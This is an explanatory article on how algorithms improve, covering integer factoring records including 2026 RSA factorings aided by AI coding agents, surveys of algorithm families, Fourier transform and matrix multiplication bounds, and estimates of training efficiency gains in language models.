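The work required to set the factoring record doubled about every ten months between 1999 and 2009, every 3.9 years between 2009 and 2020, and every 2.4 years from then until 2026. The record grew by 7.5 digits a year in the first period and by less than 2 in the second. Grace found growth of 5.5 digits a year over a longer span.

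The factoring record depends on how much computing people are willing to use as well as on their methods, so the slowdown after 2009 doesn't show that methods stopped improving. Factoring RSA-155 took relations from a large group of contributors and more than nine days on a Cray supercomputer, according to *Integer factorization records*. RSA had also ended its prize contest before the slowdown began. Judging by ratios that Boudot and colleagues give, RSA-250 required six times as much work as RSA-768 but took less than twice as many core-years (2,700 on newer machines, compared with about 1,500).

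### New software on old machines

Boudot and colleagues wanted to know how much of their success came from faster computers. They thought a comparison with RSA-768 would mean little after ten years, so they used a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which a variant of the number field sieve can solve. The problem consists of finding the exponent x for which g^x leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p, where g is also given. Another team had set the record in 2016 with a 768-bit prime. Boudot and colleagues had just solved a 795-bit case, which is about 2.25 times as hard by the formula.

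They ran their software on processors identical to those of the 2016 team. On these machines, collecting relations for the larger problem would have taken about 3,100 core-years, roughly 25 percent less than the 4,000 or so that the 2016 team had needed for the smaller one. Adjusted for difficulty, this is an efficiency gain of about 2.9 times in three and a half years, or a doubling every 2.3 years.

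That rate is faster than the doubling every 3.5 years that Koch and colleagues found for MILP, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The evidence covers one step of one computation, the adjustment relies on the formula, and the 2016 team may have chosen poor settings. The test also measured progress on discrete logarithms rather than factoring.

Most of the gain came from ideas that specialists already knew, as with the 1998 release of CPLEX. One idea, proposed in 2006, was to organise the search around products of two primes. As far as Boudot and colleagues knew, nobody had used it in a real computation before. Another was to test large batches of candidates for small prime factors together. Boudot and colleagues also built a simulator that generated fake relations to compare settings without running the full computation. It predicted the size of the final matrix to within 10 percent for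 the logarithm and 17 percent for RSA-240.

### What AI contributed in 2026

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, which develops the AI coding agent Devin, obtained the factors of RSA-260. Early coverage was unclear about the method. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) reported that Lu seemingly had not used AI, and that Lu had credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke.

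kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the technical account that Lu published six days later. Lu ran the number field sieve on a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program used for the RSA-240 and RSA-250 records. The main change was to move the computationally intensive steps to GPUs. Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation, but they did not find a new algorithm.

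Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 sixteen days later. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis lists the two factors and says only that he found them "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the work as coordinating computing capacity rather than discovering a new algorithm. The factors are easy to verify, but Weis doesn't say how he and Claude divided the work.

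| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | 2,700 core-years | 13.4 GPU-years | about 30 GPU-years |
| Elapsed time | a few months | about two weeks | ten days |
| Estimated work (RSA-250 = 1) | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

Factoring RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as much GPU time as factoring RSA-260, close to the 2.6 times that the formula predicts. If the GPUs were similar, the software used for RSA-896 was at most slightly more efficient, and most of the increase in size came from using more GPU time.

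Lu estimated that the GPU version made sieving, the search for relations, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. This figure reflects both better code and better hardware. No time-leap experiment could fully separate their effects, because the old program can't run on a GPU and much of the new code can't run without one. The whole computation would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Hall that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

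Neither 2026 record came with a control, such as an estimate of how long the programming would have taken without AI. The clearest change is in the number of people. The paper on RSA-240 and RSA-250 has six authors, while each 2026 record is credited to one person. That suggests AI saved a good deal of expert labour, though both people also had access to far more GPUs than most academic teams.

### Constant factors and exponents

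A tenfold reduction in computation is a *constant-factor* gain if it is the same for numbers of every size. At the size of RSA-260, it lets the same amount of computation factor numbers about 25 digits longer. RSA-2048, whose size is typical of keys in use today, has 617 digits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, so after another tenfold gain it would still be about 3.5 billion times harder than RSA-896 is now.

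The benefit of a better exponent grows with the size of the problem. By the two formulas, the number field sieve needs about 1/4 as many steps as the quadratic sieve for RSA-155, 1/640 as many for RSA-896, and 1/790,000,000 as many for RSA-2048. At 100 digits the quadratic sieve has a slight advantage, so a test on small numbers would not have shown the value of the number field sieve.

AI has made an improvement of this kind in another part of cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Breaking a key with a strength of k bits takes about 2^k steps, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of 18 billion billion. For a 64-bit key, the factor is only about 4 billion. A constant tenfold speedup removes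 about 3.3 bits from either key.

Published AI results have not produced a comparable change in factoring. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Such keys are obsolete but still in use, and according to the formula they are about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure.

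Later that month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to factor in polynomial time on ordinary computers, which would be a far larger improvement than the move from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve. Nobody has published such a method. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source of the rumour. The papers proved the running time of the number field sieve without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses needed, but they did not make the algorithm faster.

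## Fourier transforms, multiplication and other polynomial-time problems

Polynomial-time methods exist for most routine tasks inside a program, such as sorting a list, finding the shortest path on a map or multiplying two numbers, but nobody has published one for SAT, MILP or factoring that runs on an ordinary computer. Researchers usually report progress on the routine tasks as a better bound on the number of steps. The bound keeps only the fastest-growing part of the count and drops constant factors, so a method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps on an input of size n is called an "n²" method.

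### A survey of 113 algorithm families

PCAST's claim that better algorithms had outpaced better hardware relied on a few examples from linear and integer programming. Sherry and Thompson (2021) used a broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They picked 11 fields of computer science from the courses of 20 leading universities and took one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They identified 113 algorithm families from the 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, grouping algorithms that solve the same problem into one family. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case bound.

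One family finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. If a shop's daily results are −2, 3, 4, −6 and 5, the best run is 3 and 4. The brute-force method of 1977 adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps. By 1982 Jay Kadane had a method that needs only one pass. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and remembers the highest total so far. The gain from n³ to n steps depends entirely on the size of the input:

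| Size n | Total gain | Yearly average, 1977–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 39% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 93% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 168% |

Sherry and Thompson calculated such averages for 110 families and compared them with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

| Size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
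|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even at large sizes. These include problems whose first algorithm nobody has improved on and problems whose algorithms are still too slow to use. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one.

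On average, researchers improved each family only 1.44 times after its first algorithm, so the yearly rates average a few large jumps over decades. Grace found mostly small, fairly smooth steps. The two findings are compatible because Grace's running times also reflect tuning and better code, which don't change the bound.

Researchers improved the bounds for 34 percent of the known families in the 1970s and for a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the share may have fallen because some algorithms were already optimal, the easier ideas had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods. AI has since ruled out the first explanation for several well-known problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the theoretical computer science results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which include better bounds for integer multiplication, matrix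 multiplication and the Fourier transform.

### What published bounds leave out

Most progress in solvers would not appear in this survey. Clause learning, watched literals and restarts made SAT solvers far faster without making their worst case polynomial. LP solvers gained much of their speed from better versions of known methods. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate methods, algorithms that save memory, and programs that spread the same work over more processors.

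They counted a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement. Their example is a reduction from 2^(2n) to 2^n steps, which is useless at n = 1 billion because neither method would ever finish. At n = 50, though, it cuts the work from 2^100 steps to 2^50, which a computer doing a billion steps a second could finish in 13 days. OpenAI's October release contains such an improvement, an algorithm that solves the subset sum problem in about 2^(0.49n) steps instead of the long-standing 2^(0.5n).

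The survey can also overstate progress. For n = 1 billion, it would count a change from n⁴ to n³ steps as a billionfold gain, even though the new method would still need 10²⁷ steps, which would take about 32 billion years at a billion steps a second.

Ignoring constant factors would be a more general problem if algorithms with better bounds usually had larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, mostly from descriptions in the original papers. The gains were nearly the same with and without the constants. They acknowledge that the remaining 35 percent may be less favourable, since complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count and are more likely to have large constants. A step count also treats every step as equally fast, whereas a real program may spend most of its time waiting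 for data from memory.

### How the fast Fourier transform multiplies numbers

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Calculating it directly from n samples takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps, where log n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For a billion samples, that is about 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion.

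Programs also use the FFT to multiply very large numbers. The idea works on 12 × 34, too:

1. **Turn the numbers into polynomials.** 12 is x + 2 and 34 is 3x + 4, both at x = 10.
2. **Evaluate both at three points.** They equal 2 and 4 at x = 0, 3 and 7 at x = 1, and 1 and 1 at x = −1.
3. **Multiply point by point.** The products are 8, 21 and 1.
4. **Find the polynomial that fits.** The only quadratic with these three values is 3x² + 10x + 8.
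5. **Set x to 10.** The result is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

For long numbers, evaluating the polynomials at each point separately would take as long as ordinary multiplication. The FFT avoids this by using points that come in pairs, x and −x. The even powers of x are the same at both points and the odd powers differ only in sign, so one calculation covers both. This leaves two polynomials half as long, and the same trick applies to each. With a billion points, the halving continues for about 30 rounds.

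People have repeatedly been wrong about the limits of multiplication. Mathematicians believed for millennia that the school method, which takes about n² steps for n digits, was the fastest, according to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n log n × log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was achievable. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven) confirmed that it was fifty years later.

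Most experts expected progress to stop there. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2025) gave a reason in *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition*. They linked multiplication to swapping the rows and columns of a table on a Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer. If swapping them in an n × n table of zeros and ones takes about n² log n steps, as experts expected but nobody had proved, then multiplying n-bit numbers must take about n log n steps.

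### The results of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's release included an algorithm that multiplies n-bit numbers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) gives ε as 2^(−182), or about 1.6 × 10^(−55). Given the link from 2025, the assumption about tables must also be wrong.

The gain over n log n is a factor of (log n)^ε. That factor reaches two only when log n equals 2^(2^182), a number with about 6 × 10^54 binary digits. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous", because any positive power of log n eventually outgrows log log n, and Martin Fürer's 2007 improvement on the 1971 method was smaller than log log n. At practical sizes, however, log log n is larger than (log n)^ε. At n = 1 billion, log log n is about 5, while (log n)^ε exceeds 1 by only about 5 × 10^(−55).

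The October release also contained a similarly tiny saving for the Fourier transform. People working with AI tools then competed to increase it, and the website Big O Speedrun tracks such improvements. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) raised the saving in the exponent of log n to 0.0030201659, beating the previous record by 5.9 × 10^(−9). At n = 1 billion, the whole saving is about 1 percent, ignoring constant factors.

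Those factors make the method unusable. The construction uses components that act on up to 20^11640 coordinate axes, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and an input with k axes has at least 2^k entries. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it becomes worthwhile only for inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. Vitalik (2026) judges in *What AI math is like* that most, but not all, of the recent algorithms found by AI are galactic.

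### The Fourier transform's final exponent

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs about n times the square root of log n operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the model behind the result, the *linear circuit*. A circuit starts with the n samples. Each gate multiplies each of two available values by a constant and adds the results. Later gates can reuse any value, and each gate counts as one operation. The FFT is a linear circuit with about n log n gates.

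For any δ > 0, circuits exist with n(log n)^(1/2+δ) gates, and every circuit needs at least some constant times n(log n)^(1/2) gates. Both bounds have computer-checked proofs.

The lower bound was the greater theoretical surprise. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n gates are necessary, but only for circuits whose constants are at most 1 in absolute value. Without such restrictions, nobody had proved that any specific linear calculation needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates, a problem open since the 1970s. OpenAI's proof shows that a circuit with too few gates would make it possible to write the transform as a simple matrix plus a few corrections, and that this is impossible.

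The circuits that beat the FFT handle many inputs together. They can calculate the result at almost every output position from a polynomial of fairly low degree. The few positions where this fails are known in advance, and the circuits correct them separately.

The model leaves out much of what makes a real program slow, including moving data, accessing memory and preparing the constants, which may be huge or need extreme precision. The lower bound also applies only to circuits made of these gates. It doesn't limit integer multiplication, where theorists count operations on single bits and a program doesn't have to use a Fourier transform.

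### What the improvement could be worth in practice

Dividing n log n by n times the square root of log n leaves the square root of log n. If the FFT and the new method had equal constant factors, the gains would be:

| Size n | log n | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 5.5 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 6.3 |

Better hardware would take about eleven years to bring a gain of 5.5 at the pace Koch and colleagues measured. By comparison, replacing the direct method with the FFT cut the work by a factor of 33 million at the same size. The 2026 result settles the exponent for linear circuits, so later improvements in this model can only come from constants and very small factors.

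Constant factors could easily cancel the gain. Yao and Liu cite a version of the FFT by Josh Alman and Kevin Rao that takes about 3.75 n log n arithmetic operations when n is a power of two. For n = 2^30, just over a billion, that is about 120 billion operations. A new method that takes C n √(log n) operations would beat it at that size only if C were below about 20. OpenAI's paper doesn't give a value for C, and nobody has built a working program from it. Maier expects medical scanners, audio software and numerical libraries to keep using the FFT.

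### Matrix multiplication

The gap between bounds and software is older and wider in matrix multiplication, the calculation that dominates the training of neural networks. The school method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications. It needs eight for two 2 × 2 matrices, but Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. His method extends to larger matrices by dividing each into four blocks, then dividing the blocks in the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^2.81.

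*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists later exponents, which fell to 2.371177 in 2026. OpenAI then lowered the exponent to 2.258 and, in the October release, to 9/4. On 24 November it proved that no method can go lower. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. Experts had therefore been too pessimistic about integer multiplication and too optimistic about matrix multiplication, so their expectations are a poor guide to how much an algorithm can be improved.

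OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 bound showed that fast methods exist without constructing them. Pass then gave an explicit one. It gets c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications, in return for making the polynomials slightly longer, and repeats this until the saving outweighs the extra length. With c = 10 the exponent can already get arbitrarily close to 2.367, below the record from earlier in 2026. With c = 100 the limit is 2.261, and with c = 1,000 it is 2.251. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. If constants didn't matter, the exponents would be worth the following gains over the school method:

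| Exponent | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 2.371 (early 2026) | 77 | 330 |
| 2.25 (October 2026) | 180 | 1,000 |

Almost none of these gains have reached software. Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that used Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's 1990 algorithm or any of its successors. The matrix multiplication exponent fell by less than 0.005 between 1990 and early 2026, then by 0.12 within weeks. A forecaster who measured progress by the exponent would see a dramatic acceleration due to AI that does not appear in the running times of actual programs.

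The lower bound also makes little difference at ordinary sizes. It is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or about 2.8 million at n = 1,000. An earlier bound by Markus Bläser, of about 2.5n², already gave 2.5 million.

Better code has brought much larger practical gains. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test that multiplied two random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Three nested loops in Python took 130 to 140 seconds, while NumPy, a standard numerical library, took about 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster. This is partly because NumPy uses compiled code instead of Python loops. Libraries of this kind also arrange the work so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. They normally still use n³ multiplications, so the speedup would not count as an improvement under Sherry and Thompson's method.

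## Neural network training

Studies of progress in training neural networks usually count arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so chips and numerical libraries that run matrix multiplication and other calculations faster don't change the result. Training a language model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND operations. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

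In AI training, software is more efficient if a developer needs less computing to reach the same capability. "Software" here covers the network's design, the training procedure and the training data, so part of what the literature calls algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Researchers measure capability by loss or by benchmark scores. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 in 200 would have a loss of 5.3, and at 1 in 27 the loss would be 3.3. A benchmark score is based on the model's answers to questions. Training on practice questions can raise a benchmark score a lot while barely changing the loss on ordinary text.

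The first measurements of training efficiency came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that it doubled every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites that estimate, but the 2022 study matters now mainly because researchers adopted its statistical method for language models.

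### Trend lines and statistical models

The simpler way to estimate a rate is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less computing than any model before them, and fit a line to the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Grace's survey, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper reports a median improvement of 16 times a year across capability levels and a weighted average of 60 times.

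Each line passes through only a few models, so a single pair can distort it. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth as much compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and an equation of this form:

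loss = A / (N e^(gt))^α + B / (D e^(ht))^β

- N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before.
- t is the model's publication date, in years after a reference year.
- α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training text grow.
- g and h describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token count for more.
- A and B are constants that differ between test texts.

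Because training takes about 6ND operations, software efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fitted values imply that it doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This multiplies efficiency by about 2.7 each year, a figure usually rounded to three.

This method is fragile for other reasons. The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, and Ho, the study's first author, calls the objection potentially "quite devastating". Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation. Those that let α and β change over time, which would mean that the gain depends on the size of the model, fitted the data almost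 as well as the version the team chose.

Long-term progress is also hard to track with a single benchmark, because models soon score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. It uses 1,324 scores to estimate the abilities of 179 models and the difficulty of each benchmark. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

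The table lists the main estimates, including one by Whitfill and two colleagues. The ranges for the earlier works come from Ho's essay, which uses updated data for the 2024 study.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and two colleagues (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 | 2 to 50 (across model families) |
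| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 (spread of results) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
| MIRI (2025), overall expectation | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho (2026), best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Not all of these estimates measure the same thing. The 2024 study measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and covered only *pre-training*, when a model learns to predict text. The higher figures come from benchmarks and newer models, and partly include *post-training*, when developers later teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho's best guess is meant to cover both stages.

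A direct comparison of two models supports a severalfold efficiency gain each year, though not necessarily tenfold. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho converts the difference to an efficiency gain of a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the 2024 study for a gain of roughly a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

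### LSTMs and Transformers

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. A gain that large is not obvious from the differences in their designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs to look for the source of such gains.

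Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared the LSTM, the leading design for language models until about 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and must compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, while a Transformer can access each earlier token directly. They trained both on the same web text at a series of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

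The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. At 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times as much. These figures come from the paper's first version. A revision puts the smaller one at 7.9 and gives the following curves, where C is the number of operations and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable:

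- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 C^(−0.093)

If the Transformer gets ten times as much computing, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to match the gain, since 0.093/0.067 is 1.39 and 10^1.39 is about 24. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its budget. The improvement is scale-dependent, as it was for the chess engines that gained more than their rivals from extra computing.

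The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. For 10^23 operations, a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that much smaller models trained on much more text do better. Its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same computation. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule saves little computation at 10^20 operations, but reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23.

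Other changes to the Transformer added little. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer with their 2017 versions. Multiplying the losses from replacing each one separately predicts a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but replacing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. They compare replacing a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Studies that test improvements one at a time and multiply the results will therefore tend to exaggerate the total.

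The paper's first version extended the curves to 10^23 operations and estimated a total gain of over 20,000 times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91 percent of that gain, counted in doublings. The revision breaks down the gain from 2012 to 2023 at the largest budgets of 2023.

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 |
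| All other changes | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

A 3,360-fold gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, about 6.5 times as large, but that gap is modest given both methods' wide margins of error.

This breakdown means that a yearly rate of efficiency improvement depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps the same Transformer design and only increases its computing budget, by about fivefold a year, the growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an earlier Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) contrasts the first version's total of about 21,400 for growing budgets with its total of only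 155 for a budget fixed at 10^18 operations. As in chess, the fixed-budget figure is the better guide to research on a fixed stock of computers, and even that figure comes mostly from the single switch to Transformers.

### How far the experiment can carry the conclusion

The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, and those for LSTMs stayed below 10^17. Applying the results at 10^23 means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude, which makes a small error in the curves very large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so the conclusion about where the gains came from is more reliable than any of the totals.

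The comparison may also understate what LSTMs can do. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published little on scaling up LSTMs, and better training settings could narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than Transformers with the same amount of compute. The 352-fold gain is therefore an advantage over the LSTMs of the 2010s, and researchers might have achieved much of it by improving LSTMs instead.

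Some of the "other changes" may also depend on scale. The largest is the *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant twofold gain from earlier papers, but Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both, the gain grows with scale. These estimates differ widely, but either would strengthen the case that scale-dependent changes dominate.

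Counting operations also leaves out changes that make large training runs possible. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes multi-query attention, which reduces a Transformer's memory use. This method saved no training compute in a test on a model with 165 million parameters, but memory becomes a serious constraint in much larger models. In the same test, three improvements that help at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain.

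In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach checked the results of the earlier experiments against the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest begun in 2024 to train a model of about GPT-2's smallest size to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. With data and model size held fixed, the gains since 2019 were about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. The earlier experiments imply almost the same yearly rate at 10^18 operations, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because their figure includes the switch to Transformers and the speedrun started with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun 6.77-fold, so the experiments probably missed some useful changes.

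The speedrun's improvements worked only slightly better on small models than on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This supports the finding that most changes do not depend on scale, but it can't confirm that the switch from LSTMs does depend on it.

Steven Byrnes (2026) also concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a few large changes account for most of the progress. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. A commenter objected that the experiments covered only six changes and left out more than a dozen used in leading Chinese models, including a new optimizer, Muon, that may alone be worth a factor of two. One of the paper's authors replied that these came after the study period, which ended in mid-2023.

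### Better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) instead attributes most algorithmic progress to improvements in training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's larger training set and to text written or selected to teach the skills that benchmarks test, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Companies that produce specialised training data, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, which suggests that AI developers find such data valuable. Millidge presents this explanation as an opinion based on experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

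Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. It was in effect a time-leap experiment with data in place of computers. They combined seven training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models with these combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

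| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| New data, old recipe | 12.0 |
| Old data, new recipe | 3.7 |
| New data and new recipe | about 15 |

Data clearly contributed more, but the figure in the last row, which comes from Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold progress a year, is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate effects would give. They describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but that does not mean that the savings in computing multiply. Once a developer has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe seems to add only about a quarter more efficiency at this scale.

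These proportions may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so removing poor text helps it a lot, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering became less useful as computing increased, until it was better not to filter at all. If that holds generally, small experiments overstate the value of careful filtering and understate the value of the Transformer. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts. Most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only improve a fixed archive so much.

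Byrnes points out that the 2024 study measured loss on fixed texts, which better training data should improve only slightly. The data explanation therefore fits the higher estimates from benchmarks better than it fits the original figure of three. Unlike scale dependence, it also explains Ho's observation that models kept improving over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

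The speedrun's yearly gain rises from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold when it includes changes in data. Gundlach doubts that better text accounts for most of the gain from data, because GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times or more, while its modern replicas are trained once on a larger collection. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the quantity held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly.

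The cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how many of these causes can combine. According to the programmer Andrej Karpathy, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source model, matched it on a set of benchmarks for $73. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold reduction:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
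| Code better adapted to the hardware | 2.5 |

Only the total was measured, and Byrnes offers the factors as a plausible example. If they are about right, data was the largest cause but accounted for only about a third of the reduction, counted in doublings.

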